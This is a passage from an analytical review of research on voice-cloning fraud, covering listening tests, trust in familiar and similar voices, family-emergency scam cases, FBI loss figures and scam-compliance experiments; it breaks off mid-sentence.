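Listeners in Lavan and colleagues' study could barely tell clones from real recordings, and they tended to judge voices as human. The researchers used the same ElevenLabs service as Barrington and colleagues, but they gave it about four minutes of speech per person and regenerated any clip with an obvious flaw. A fraudster can also choose the best of several takes for a voicemail, but not in a live conversation. The researchers also removed breaths and similar noises from both the clones and the human recordings, which took away some of the evidence that a real person was speaking, so an ordinary call may be easier to judge.

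How readily people call a voice human also depends on the other voices they hear. In a further experiment by Lavan and colleagues, listeners who heard the 40 human recordings among generic AI voices called 81% of them human, compared with only 62% for listeners who heard the same recordings among clones. Perhaps the clones were so convincing that those listeners began to doubt their own judgment.

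Müller and Choong found that players caught about as many fakes in 2026 as in 2021 (71.2% against 72.9%) but recognised fewer real recordings (64.1% against 72.7%). They conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have come to distrust real speech. Players did become more inclined to answer "AI" (measured by c), but their ability to tell real from fake (d′) also fell. If they had kept their 2021 ability and only become more suspicious, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes. Greater suspicion therefore seems to have hidden a loss of ability. This fits with players catching only 65.4% of the clips from commercial systems and from those built like language models, against 74.9% for older designs. Some of the apparent distrust may come from changes in the genuine recordings, since one of the collections dates from 2022.

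Listeners this poor at detecting clones can't become more suspicious without also rejecting many real voices. With the ability that Barrington and colleagues measured, a listener who rejected 90% of clones would also reject about 71% of real voices. A mother who applied that standard on the phone would hang up on her real daughter most of the time. In practice she is probably more inclined to believe the voice, because she hasn't been told to expect fakes, as people in these tests were.

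### Scam scripts and divided attention

Most listening tests use neutral sentences and undistracted volunteers. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used openings for scam calls about bank fraud, unpaid tax, lotteries and prizes. Two men and two commercial synthetic voices delivered the same scripts, once calmly and once urgently, and 22 Americans judged the 16 clips. They classified 37.5% correctly, which the paper describes as below chance. But the researchers counted "unsure" answers as wrong, so a listener who guessed on some clips and answered "unsure" on others would also score below 50%. The near-zero d′, a measure of how well listeners distinguished human from synthetic voices, is more informative, although with only two voices of each kind it may partly reflect those particular voices.

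The listeners' explanations help explain why they did so badly. They took filler words, pauses and emotion as signs of a human being, but every speaker's script included the same "ums" and hesitations. Some also relied on the situation, answering "AI" however the voice sounded because, for example, banks use automated callers. The synthetic voices did not imitate anyone in particular, so the experiment shows that people can mistake software for a human scammer, but not whether they would mistake it for someone they know.

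Gohsen and colleagues tested whether distraction makes people worse at telling cloned voices from real ones. They trained a cloning system on at least an hour of each newsreader's speech and let 30 volunteers hear about 15 seconds of each real voice. The volunteers then judged clips either with full attention or while watching a stream of digits and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy was 68% with full attention and 66% with the digit task, a difference well within chance (p = .6). However, 19 of the 30 volunteers found judging clips no harder with the digit task than without it. The task also doesn't reproduce the fear of hearing that a relative is in custody, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a frightened person listens.

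Accuracy rose to 75% when the volunteers heard the clips over news footage that did not show the speaker. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that a second stimulus may help some people concentrate. But practice may account for part of the gain, because the video task always came last, after each person had judged 48 other clips. The video task also contained only eight items.

### Listeners who know the speaker

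A mother who has heard her daughter's voice for years can compare a clone with a detailed memory, which should help her notice mistakes. But people also recognise a familiar voice quickly and may then stop checking.

In a 2021 experiment that Gohsen and colleagues review, Barnekow and colleagues cloned a university professor's voice and played it to people who knew the professor. These listeners identified the clone correctly only 37% of the time. The 102 participants answered online and chose from five replies, including "no idea", so the figure isn't directly comparable with a score on a two-way choice. Finding out whether knowing the professor helped or hurt would also require strangers' scores on the same clone.

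*Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared known and unknown speakers. Seventeen Mandarin speakers heard pairs of sentences from two acquaintances and two strangers, decided whether each pair came from one person, and rated the similarity from 1 to 7. Knowing the speaker made no significant difference to accuracy, but listeners responded faster to familiar voices (0.75 seconds against 0.85) and gave them lower similarity ratings (an average of 3.56 against 3.93). The ratings were lower for genuine pairs as well as for pairs with a clone, so listeners were judging familiar voices more strictly in general and were not better at detecting synthetic ones.

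Sentence type mattered more. For statements, listeners were right about 87% of the time whether or not the pair included a clone. For questions, they were right on 94.6% of genuine pairs but only 82.6% of pairs with a clone. A Mandarin question can differ from a statement only in its pitch, and the cloning system apparently reproduced that pitch less faithfully. A clone that passes for the person when reading a story might therefore fail to pass when asking a question, at least in Mandarin and with this system.

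In *A barrier or a booster?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people recognise emotion in voices, also with 17 Mandarin speakers. Listeners recognised happiness, sadness and anger more accurately in a stranger's real voice than in synthetic versions, but for fear the difference was not significant (p = .07). When all the voices were synthetic, listeners recognised happiness better in the clone of someone they knew than in the clone of a stranger, but took longer to recognise fear. Xu and colleagues suggest that a familiar voice may seem uncanny when a synthetic version of it expresses fear. A simpler explanation may be that the fearful clone did not match how listeners knew their acquaintance to speak, because the acquaintance had recorded only neutral sentences and the researchers took the emotional pitch from a student of broadcasting.

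Familiarity also affects what people think of the speaker. According to Lavan and colleagues' summary of *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices* (Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan, 2025), people rated clones of strangers as warmer and more competent than recordings of the same strangers. When they knew the voice, or it was their own, how favourably they rated the clone depended on how closely it resembled the original.

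### Voices that resemble the listener's own

Listeners do not seem to trust a stranger's voice less when it sounds synthetic. Lavan and colleagues had listeners rate trustworthiness from 0 to 100 before telling them that AI was involved. The clones scored 58.9 and the human recordings 57.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Most experiments on whether a voice gains trust by resembling a particular person have used the listener's own voice.

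Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, recorded a group of Germans and used software to turn each voice into a voiceprint, a list of 256 numbers much like the speaker embeddings used in cloning. Each of 93 participants then rated real recordings, up to five seconds long, of about 100 strangers of the same gender. Participants gave somewhat higher ratings to voices closer to their own, with a median correlation of .16 between similarity and trust and .15 between similarity and liking. For a typical participant, similarity therefore accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how they ranked the strangers.

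The effect grew stronger as the voices became more alike. With trust on a scale from 0 to 1 and s as the cosine similarity between the two voiceprints, Jaggy and colleagues fitted the curve

trust = 0.50 + 0.06s + 0.31s²

The formula gives 0.50 at s = 0, about 0.53 at s = 0.25, and about 0.61 at s = 0.5. A clone of the listener's own voice would have a higher s, but the formula describes different people who happen to sound alike and may not hold for a copy.

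University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (2026) describes a marketing study, co-authored by Kimberly Hyun, that looked for the same preference in business decisions. Hyun compared the timbre of entrepreneurs' voices with that of the investors who financed them, in more than 7,000 pitches from the television series *Shark Tank*, and found similar voices more persuasive. Timbre is the quality that distinguishes two voices even at the same pitch and volume. Broadcast pitches can't isolate the effect of the voice, because people from the same region or social background often sound alike, and investors might favour someone from their own background for other reasons.

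Hyun also analysed over 2,000 Kickstarter fundraising campaigns. She explains in Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) that she had no recordings of the backers, so she measured how close each speaker's voice was to an average one, assuming that an average voice sounds familiar to most people. Jaggy and colleagues tested average voices directly and found that people liked them no better than other voices and trusted them hardly any more (a median correlation of .04). The Kickstarter result may therefore have little to do with how much the speaker sounds like the listener.

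Hyun's experiments, which used AI voices similar but not identical to the participants' own, are better evidence. She told Nautilus that similarity matters most when people have no other way to evaluate what they are hearing. Similarly, trustworthy-looking faces lost most of their influence once players knew how their partners had behaved. Hyun also expects that a voice too close to the listener's own could become creepy.

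In *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (2022), Schanke, Burtch and Ray had people play an investment game with a talking software agent. According to the legal review site Jotwell, the agent spoke either in a random voice or in a clone of the participant's own, and the researchers told only some participants that it was a bot. The later journal version, *Digital Lyrebirds*, reports that participants trusted the agent significantly more when it had their own voice. The effect grew with the clarity and quality of the audio, and came partly from a feeling that the agent was similar to them.

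The researchers found no evidence that disclosure weakened the effect. Disclosure could still matter, but the result makes sense if the voice works through a feeling of similarity. A participant who feels at ease with the agent because it sounds like her isn't mistaken about its identity, so disclosure has no false belief to correct. But if a mother pays because she thinks her daughter is calling, telling her the truth should remove most of her reason to pay.

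### The voice of a lecturer or a content creator

Kuch and colleagues compared a known and an unknown cloned voice on the same virtual character in two experiments. In the first, 17 students heard the voice of their lecturer as the known voice. In the second, the known voices were those of two online content creators, and the participants were 65 of their followers. Participants first rated the real person from memory, then the character with each voice, and the researchers measured how far each rating of the character was from the rating of the person. If a student gave the lecturer 6 for likability, the character with the lecturer's voice 4 and the character with the unknown voice 3, the distances would be 2 and 3, so the known voice would have brought the character's rating one point closer to the lecturer's.

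Among the students, the lecturer's voice reduced the distance for likability from 2.56 to 1.96 points and for agreeableness from 1.74 to 1.28. Competence and the other four personality traits showed no significant change. Neither effect reappeared in the second experiment, where only the distance for extraversion fell significantly, from 1.19 to 1.02 (p = .041). Kuch and colleagues tested eight outcomes in that experiment without correcting for the number of tests. If the voice had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one result would be significant about a third of the time.

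Only the second experiment measured trust. The familiar voice did not significantly narrow the gap between trust in the character and trust in the creator, which is evidence against a transfer of trust. It is weaker evidence that the voice left trust in the character unchanged, because that rating could change while the gap stayed the same size. For example, if a follower rates the creator 3.5, the gap is the same whether they rate the character 3 or 4.

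The participants' comments fit Kuch and colleagues' distinction between recognising a speaker and transferring that speaker's traits. Seventeen comments on the known voice mentioned recognition, often adding that something was different from the original. Recognising the voice gave people a standard that the character failed to meet. Three comments on the known voice complained that it didn't suit the character's appearance, compared with one on the unfamiliar voice. Only one called the known voice natural or pleasant, compared with five for the unfamiliar voice. These counts are too small to be strong evidence, but they suggest that people can judge an unconvincing copy more harshly when they know the voice.

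### Why the results differ

One difference is whose voice it is. A voice similar to the listener's own can produce a mild general warmth without the listener noticing why, and Kuch and colleagues cite earlier work in which similarity made robots more likable whether or not people were aware of it. A lecturer's voice brings a particular person to mind, with faults as well as merits, and invites comparison. Trust can transfer from that person only if the listener already trusted them. The tests also measured different things: Schanke and colleagues observed choices in a game, while Kuch and colleagues compared questionnaire answers. A small feeling of ease might affect a choice without changing a considered opinion of someone's character.

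The virtual character is probably a larger problem. Its stiff face and limited expression were the most common theme in the comments, with 15 mentions for the unknown voice and 13 for the known one. Everyone could see that the lecturer was not the one speaking. Kuch and colleagues note that familiar cloned voices have remained persuasive in emotional telephone scenarios, where people hear the caller but see no mismatched face. The clones were also of modest quality, since both experiments used open-source systems that participants sometimes found artificial. Schanke and colleagues found that trust rose with audio quality.

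None of these trust experiments used the voice of a listener's parent, partner or child. Close relatives know the voice better than students know a lecturer's, and *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025) reports that the brain represents such voices more distinctly. A relative may therefore reject a clone that a student would accept. But a relative who does accept it has much more trust in the person being imitated, and an obligation to help them. The caller's story can also make a flawed clone more believable. If the caller poses as a daughter who has just been in an accident, the mother can notice that the voice sounds wrong and attribute it to the accident.

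## How family-emergency calls with cloned voices work, and what they cost

A family-emergency call is a telephone fraud in which someone poses as a relative in trouble, or as that relative's lawyer or kidnapper, and demands money immediately. Criminals made these calls, often called grandparent scams, before they could easily clone a voice. A cloned voice replaces one part of the scam, the few seconds when the relative seems to speak.

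### How each stage prevents checking

The supposed relative usually speaks first, and only briefly. In victims' accounts, the voice is sobbing or panicking and says little beyond an apology and a rough account of what went wrong. Because the voice is heard so briefly, the listener has little to compare with memory, and the scammer avoids personal questions that are hard to answer convincingly through a live clone. Emily Wu, an attorney at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, describes callers who speak softly or make an excuse for sounding different. Callers without a clone need such an excuse, but it also helps explain the flaws in a poor clone.

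A second person then takes over as the lawyer or kidnapper. The victim doesn't know how this stranger should sound, so she has no reason to doubt his voice. He can answer questions and adapt the story. The supposed daughter is no longer on the line, so the victim can't test her with a question about the family.

The demand for secrecy keeps the victim from talking to people who might check the story. According to Wu, the "grandchild" may claim to be under a gag order or beg the victim not to tell the parents, who are most likely to know where the grandchild really is. A caller posing as a kidnapper gets the same result with threats. If he also keeps the victim on the line, he ties up the phone she would use to call her daughter.

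A victim can check the story by phoning the relative, which takes about a minute, so the caller has to make checking seem dangerous. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (2025) describes false kidnappings in which criminals alter photographs from social media, send them as proof of life, and threaten violence unless the family pays immediately. A mother who sees a one-in-ten chance that a man will kill her daughter may well pay $5,000, even if she doubts the voice. Phoning her daughter first could save her the money, but it's only the better choice to her if she believes the call won't put her daughter at risk.

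The last stage is a payment that is hard to reverse, so a victim who learns the truth an hour later has usually lost the money. CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026) summarises a November 2026 FTC warning that lists wire transfers, cryptocurrency, payment apps and gift cards as payment methods. Wu adds couriers who collect the money at the victim's door. In the same warning, the FTC says that criminals gather details such as where relatives live from social media, and can fake video as well as voices. It therefore advises people to contact the family independently, however convincing the caller sounds.

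Only the first voice in this sequence works through who seems to be speaking, and the rest works through what the caller says. The two effects don't simply add up, because a deadline only puts pressure on someone who believes a relative is in trouble, and sobbing alone contains no request.

### Sharon Brightwell, Florida, July 2025

Sharon Brightwell, a recently retired woman in Dover, near Tampa, answered her phone on 9 July 2025 and heard a young woman sobbing. The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving, and that the police had taken her phone. WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice* (2025) reports that the call came from a number that looked like Brightwell's daughter's. FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter* reports that the caller explained why she was using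 a different number. The difference matters for judging how convincing the voice was, because a familiar number would have given Brightwell another reason to believe her daughter was calling.

A man who said he was the daughter's lawyer then asked for $15,000 in cash as bail. He told Brightwell not to tell the bank what the money was for, saying it could affect her daughter's credit. She withdrew the cash, put it in a box as instructed, and gave it to a driver who came to the house. In another call, the caller said that the unborn child had died and that the family would sue unless it received $30,000.

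Brightwell's grandson was with her and was just as frightened, according to his mother, whose voice had been cloned, in The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice*. His presence didn't protect Brightwell, because he had no independent information either. He realised that it was a scam when his mother texted him on her lunch break. In WFLA's version, he was on the phone with a family friend, who then called Brightwell with her real daughter on the line. In both versions, the family recognised the scam as soon as they heard by another route from the daughter, who had been at work.

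### Deborah Del Mastro, California, May 2026

In *The Worst Day of My Life*, her written testimony to the US Senate's Committee on Aging, Del Mastro (2026) describes a call she received at 10:22 a.m. on 14 May, while having breakfast with her husband in Martinez, California. A man said he had her daughter and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. Del Mastro then heard a woman crying, panicking and saying sorry to her mother.

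The man asked about panic attacks before Del Mastro heard the voice. If her daughter did have them, the question would have seemed to prove that he was with her. Even if he was guessing, it prepared Del Mastro to hear a panicked voice and gave her an explanation in advance for anything that sounded wrong.

The man came back on the line and said that the 37-year-old daughter had witnessed a drug deal. He claimed to work for a Mexican cartel, demanded $20,000, and threatened murder and sexual violence. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that he ordered Del Mastro not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her, and told her to get dressed and leave at once. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026) says the ordeal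 lasted five and a half hours and the caller sent her husband from place to place too.

Finally the man told Del Mastro that her daughter would be released at a grocery store. Nobody was there, so Del Mastro phoned her daughter, who had been at work all day. Del Mastro, a Navy veteran, described herself in Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) as "usually very good in a crisis". The voice that sounded like her daughter's had lasted only moments, and it was mostly the man, a stranger, who kept her from checking during hours of threats.

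### Whether the voices were clones

Both women are certain they recognized the voice. Brightwell told WFLA that she knows her daughter's cry, and Del Mastro's testimony includes "IT WAS HER VOICE" in capitals. Apart from their accounts, there is little public evidence that the voices were cloned. Detectives had not publicly confirmed the use of AI when FOX 13 covered the Brightwell case, and the idea that the scammers took the voice from social media comes from the family. In the Del Mastro case, Good Morning America called the AI "suspected" in May, and Arshad reported in October that the police were still investigating.

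A mother can mistake someone else's voice for her child's even without voice cloning. In *Virtual Kidnappings Part 1*, a 2020 podcast episode from AARP, the American organisation for older people, Kathie Gross describes answering the phone only an hour after dropping her daughter off. She "immediately heard my daughter's voice" say that someone had taken her in a van. Cloning tools were much cruder then, so the voice was more likely an actor's.

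The victims' certainty is also weaker evidence of cloning than it seems, because people who don't believe the voice rarely pay and rarely appear in the news. Suppose, with invented figures, that scammers make 1,000 calls with an actor and fool one person in 100, and make 100 calls with a clone and fool one in 10. Each method produces 10 victims. All 20 would say they recognised the voice, so nobody could tell from their statements which 10 had heard a clone, even though the clone was ten times as effective per call.

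The sobbing doesn't settle whether the voice was a clone or an actor either. Clones tend to reproduce the delivery in the recording they copy, and few people post videos of themselves in hysterics, so a convincing cry should be harder to clone than a calm sentence. Crying also hides much of what makes a voice individual, which makes an actor's job easier. A recording of the call, or the scammers' account with a cloning service, would settle the question. Scammers could certainly have obtained a clone. Arshad cites a Consumer Reports test from March 2025 in which four of six popular cloning products asked users only to tick a box saying they had the right to copy the voice.

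Doubt about whether a voice was cloned tends to disappear as such stories spread. *Incident 1505* in the AI Incident Database says that scammers "reportedly" used AI and played what Del Mastro "believed was" her daughter's voice. *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), presents the clone as a fact and as the direct cause of the loss. Software generated the entry's summary of the case. Anyone who counts incidents from such an entry will record the clone as confirmed when it is only plausible.

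The victims paid because they believed their daughters were in danger, so it made little difference to them whether the voice was cloned or an actor's. The distinction matters for estimating what AI has added. If an actor made these calls, they are evidence that an apparent identity can be powerful, and that a frightened parent may accept a voice with little resemblance to their child's.

### Colleagues and officials

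Some impersonators pose as a victim's senior colleagues instead of relatives. In 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong at Arup, a British engineering firm, received a request that he suspected was phishing. He put his doubts aside after joining a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, because they looked and sounded like people he knew. Arshad reports that they were all deepfakes and that the worker paid out HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million.

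The Arup case is better evidence of a source effect than either family call. The worker doubted the request before the video call and complied afterwards, so seeing familiar faces seems to have persuaded him when the request alone had not. But this is a single case, and the call presumably included explanations too. The others on the call also appeared to accept the request, which is itself a form of persuasion.

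The messages impersonating US officials used less pressure. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages since April. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), published that December, traces the activity to 2023 and adds White House and Cabinet officials and members of Congress to those impersonated. The impostors briefly discussed a subject the target knew well and almost immediately suggested moving to an encrypted messaging app. There they might offer a meeting with the president or mention a possible seat on a company's board.

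Only some of the impostors asked for money. Others wanted a copy of a passport, an introduction to an acquaintance, or an authentication code that would give them the target's contact list. These requests look small, so a target has less reason to check them than a demand for $15,000. A stolen contact list also helps the impostor pose as someone the next target knows. Figures for money lost can therefore leave out considerable damage.

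How well a target knows the person being impersonated may affect whether they check who is calling. For *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, presented at the 2025 Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security, Zhang, Xian and Schuab interviewed seven people about deepfake scams they had experienced. The participants mostly relied on a familiar voice and the social situation instead of verifying who was speaking. They more readily believed impersonations of people they knew moderately well and checked them less often, so they took longer to discover the deception. This may be because people know a close relative well enough to notice mistakes and can reach them easily, but remember a senior colleague's voice in less detail and are reluctant to question him. Seven interviews are too few to establish how common this pattern is. Close relatives can also fail to check when a caller frightens them enough, as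 the Brightwell and Del Mastro cases show.

### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints that the public filed with its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. Of these, 22,364 were AI-related, with losses of about $893 million out of $20.9 billion. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI had not published figures for AI-related complaints before, so they can't yet show a trend.

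| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses to that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| All types, including others | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

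Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Some of it involves impersonation, such as the generated videos described by the FBI in which celebrities and chief executives seem to endorse a scheme. But much of it involves software that writes to thousands of people at once. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, is the category closest to the Arup case.

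The FBI calls family-emergency calls "distress" scams and counts them under confidence and romance fraud. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to them, about 0.6% of the AI-related total. The FBI doesn't make clear whether that figure covers every distress scam or only those in which the victim mentioned AI. If it covers them all, the amount lost to calls with cloned voices is even smaller.

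A complaint is "AI-related" if it refers to AI, whether or not AI was used. The label covers complaints from victims who suspect a clone, with or without evidence, and from investors who lost money on a fake AI trading program that contained no AI. Victims who heard a clone but thought it was an actor are left out. Total investment losses exceeded $8 billion, while losses in complaints that mentioned AI were $632 million. The FBI cites this gap as evidence that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, but the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters had not used AI.

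The AI-related complaints in the breakdown by type also add up to only 13,496, which leaves out 8,868 complaints and about $95 million in losses. The table for all complaints has a similar gap, so the problem isn't specific to AI. Some distress calls may be among the missing complaints.

Older fraud victims lose more. Complainants aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the losses, about $112,000 each on average. Distress calls can't account for most of these losses, because total losses from such calls were only about $5 million.

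### From reported losses to real ones

Most victims of fraud never report it, so real losses must be higher than reported ones. Consumer Federation of America's *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026) puts the true cost of online scams at 7 to 25 times the reported amount. The FTC estimated that older adults may have lost as much as $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 34 times the $2.4 billion they reported, according to CyberGuy's *Why scammers are targeting grandparents harder than ever*. People of all ages reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the FTC in 2025, according to AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026). This total overlaps with the FBI's, so the two can't be added together.

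Unverified attribution works in the other direction, because some of the callers in distress scams will have been actors. If the $5 million covers all reported distress scams, a rough estimate is

losses to cloned-voice calls = reported losses × underreporting factor × share in which a clone spoke

The estimated loss is $7 million with an underreporting factor of 7 and a cloned voice in 20% of cases, and $100 million with a factor of 25 and a clone in 80%. Both percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the real share. If the $5 million instead covers only complaints that mentioned AI, victims who heard a clone without suspecting it would add to the total. The underreporting factors are for fraud in general, and people may be more or less willing to report a call like Brightwell's than a bad investment. The uncertainty is far greater than headlines quoting $893 million suggest,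 but even $100 million is a small part of what Americans lose to fraud.

Surveys give much higher rates than complaints do. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. AI or a deepfake was involved in 12% of the scams in the survey, compared with 2.2% of complaints in the FBI's data. If each person had suffered one scam, 12% would be 1.8 million people, about 80 times the number of AI-related complaints. Part of the difference is real, because a survey reaches people who never filed a report, but the respondents were no better equipped to identify AI than the FBI's complainants. The survey found no age difference in how likely people were to fall victim, which fits the FBI's figures if older people mainly lose more each time.

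Security companies' surveys can produce even higher rates because of how they define an incident. A survey that counts attempted calls will find far more cases than one that counts payments. A question about "you or someone you know" counts the same incident many times. If one person in 1,000 has had such a call, and each respondent answers for themselves and 30 acquaintances, about 3% will say yes. Mistaken answers also distort estimates more when the event is rare. In a country with about 265 million adults, one mistaken "yes" in every 200 answers adds 1.3 million people to the estimated number of victims. Companies that sell scam protection also have little incentive to choose the narrower question.

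Technical figures from the same companies can be mistaken for fraud success rates. For example, Arshad quotes an 85% match that the security firm McAfee reported for a test clone. That figure measures how similar the clone was to the original voice.

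## Experiments on who complies with a scam call

Researchers can use experiments to measure a compliance rate, the share of people who do, or say they would do, what a message asks. Fraud complaints can't provide this rate because they don't show how many people heard the same call and hung up. But researchers can't frighten participants and take their savings, so every experiment leaves out something that makes a real call work, such as the money at stake, the surprise or the familiar voice.

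### A familiar voice from a familiar number

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) is the experiment closest to the calls that Brightwell and Del Mastro received. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. After grouping the participants' experiences by theme, the researchers concluded that a familiar voice calling from a trusted number was highly persuasive in getting people to do what the scammer asked. The pairs thought the scam would work particularly well as a family emergency, and the only immediate defence they could think of was a family code word.

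Seven recipients are too few to give a compliance rate. Even if all seven had complied, the true rate could be as low as 59%. The study also had no comparison group, such as people who received the same request in a stranger's voice or from an unknown number, so it can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number or the request. *Cloned Vishing*, a student project by Rackliffe presented at the hacker conference DEF CON, also found voice clones convincing, but its sample was narrow.

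The 2026 experiment by Kuch and colleagues best isolates the effect of a familiar voice. It found no significant effect on trust, but participants only rated a virtual character and did not have to decide whether to do what a caller asked.

### What the caller's number adds

Criminals can make a phone display a false number, which is called spoofing. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) tested several features of scam calls, including the number and name displayed, on people who didn't know they were in an experiment.

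In March 2017, Tu and colleagues used an automatic dialler to call 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University and play a recorded message. Recipients who pressed 1 were asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number, which criminals can use for identity fraud. The system recorded only whether they entered any digits. It then told them about the study and asked whether the scam had convinced them. The researchers classed people as "possibly tricked" if they entered a digit and did not afterwards say they were unconvinced.

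The researchers prepared ten versions of the call and sent each to 300 people. Two versions told recipients that their pay would be withheld and differed only in what the phone displayed. One showed just a number, while the other also showed the name "W-2 Administration", after the American wage and tax form. The call with the name possibly tricked 31 people (10.3%), and the call without it 21 (7.0%). The difference could be due to chance (p = .147; 95% interval from about −1 to +8 percentage points). Of the ten-person gap, five came from more people entering digits when they saw the name, and five from fewer people saying, when asked afterwards, that they were unconvinced.

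The paper's abstract nevertheless describes spoofed caller ID as having a significant effect, based on a comparison of area codes. A message about a tax lawsuit, supposedly from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), possibly tricked 12 of 300 people when it came from a toll-free number and 2 of 300 when it came from a Washington number (p = .041 after correction for the number of tests). But Tu and colleagues tried three area codes and tested the two that differed most, which makes a significant result more likely by chance.

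ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) reports that people who had entered digits said the company caller ID helped convince them. But few of them answered the follow-up questions, and people can be wrong about what persuaded them, so the effect of a trusted number remains uncertain. It could be larger for a relative's call, because a daughter's name in the phone's contact list is much more familiar than "W-2 Administration", an invented department.

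The supposed sender and its story mattered much more than the display. Calls about pay or a bonus at the university possibly tricked 39 of 600 people (6.5%), while calls about tax from the IRS possibly tricked 3 of 600 (0.5%). The university calls came from a local number and the IRS calls from Washington, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. When both came from local numbers, the message about withheld pay possibly tricked 21 of 300 people and the one about a tax lawsuit only 6.

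This is a combined effect of who seemed to be calling and what the caller said, because an employer and a tax office can't plausibly tell the same story. Threats and rewards produced similar results (23 and 19 of 600), so fear alone doesn't explain it. ASU News reports that most tax-call recipients who completed the survey already knew that the IRS does not make such calls, so naming the IRS revealed the scam to them.

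These percentages understate how persuasive the calls were, because most calls reached voicemail. Of the 256 people who pressed 1 to continue, 148 (58%) entered at least one digit. The numbers are also too small to show whether a human voice works better than a synthetic one. A recorded human voice possibly tricked six of 300 people, and a synthetic voice possibly tricked two (p = .155).

### Five scams and 4,100 listeners

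Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, surveyed 4,100 people chosen to represent American adults who use the internet. Voice phishing is telephone fraud in which the caller pretends to be someone else. Each participant judged one recording or transcript, assigned at random from 37 versions. The scams involved a MasterCard account, a Gmail account, a donation, a grandmother and the police, and a sister in distress. Participants had no money at risk and only said whether they would do what the caller asked. The researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as compliance.

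| Call | Would or might comply |
|---|---|
| Sister in distress, cloned voice | 36.1% |
| Donation, human voice | 32.6% |
| Grandmother and police, human voice | 24.1% |
| Average across the five scams | 16.5% |

The average of 16.5% depends on which scams the researchers chose, so it doesn't mean that one American in six would comply with a typical scam call. Including "unsure" answers also raises the rates. If half of the 36.1% were unsure, only about 18% agreed to do what the supposed sister asked. In a real call, an unsure person might pay under pressure or phone the sister first.

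Heiding and colleagues also report that the odds of complying were 5.33 times as high for the sister call as for the MasterCard call. Odds are the share who comply divided by the share who don't, so a rate of 36.1% corresponds to odds of 0.361 / 0.639 = 0.565. Dividing by 5.33 gives odds of 0.106 for the MasterCard call, which is a rate of about 10%. The sister call therefore persuaded nearly four times as many people, not more than five times as many. (This assumes that the researchers' statistical model did not adjust for other differences between the groups.)

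That gap doesn't measure the effect of a familiar voice, because the story changed along with the voice. The MasterCard, Gmail and donation scams all used the same five AI voices, but the sister call used a clone made with ElevenLabs' software. Participants also seem not to have known the person whose voice was cloned. The researchers assigned prepared recordings at random, so they can't have used a clone of each participant's own sister, and participants had to imagine that a stranger's voice was hers.

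The donation appeal came from an unknown caller with no family connection, yet its rate was only 3.5 percentage points lower than the sister's. If each version had about 111 listeners (4,100 divided by 37), the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 16 points, so the survey can't show which call was more effective. A sympathetic story can apparently do almost as well as a supposed relative when the listener doesn't know either voice. The rate for a clone of the listener's real sister could be very different.

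Participants also rated how persuasive, trustworthy and human the caller seemed, and how they felt about the caller. Of these ratings, persuasiveness best predicted compliance, whether or not participants thought the caller was AI. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the content and delivery of a message matter more than a perfect imitation of a human voice. But the result is partly circular, because someone willing to do what a caller asks will naturally rate that caller as persuasive. The four ratings also rose and fell together, so their separate effects are hard to distinguish. The result also concerns how human a voice sounds rather than whose voice it seems to be. A clone of a sister's voice could persuade someone because it sounds like her, and that effect would then be included in the persuasiveness rating.

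### Suspicion of every caller

Participants identified 70.3% of the AI voices as AI, which sounds like a useful level of skill. But they identified human voices as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the recording. Averaging the two kinds of voice corrects for a tendency to answer "AI":

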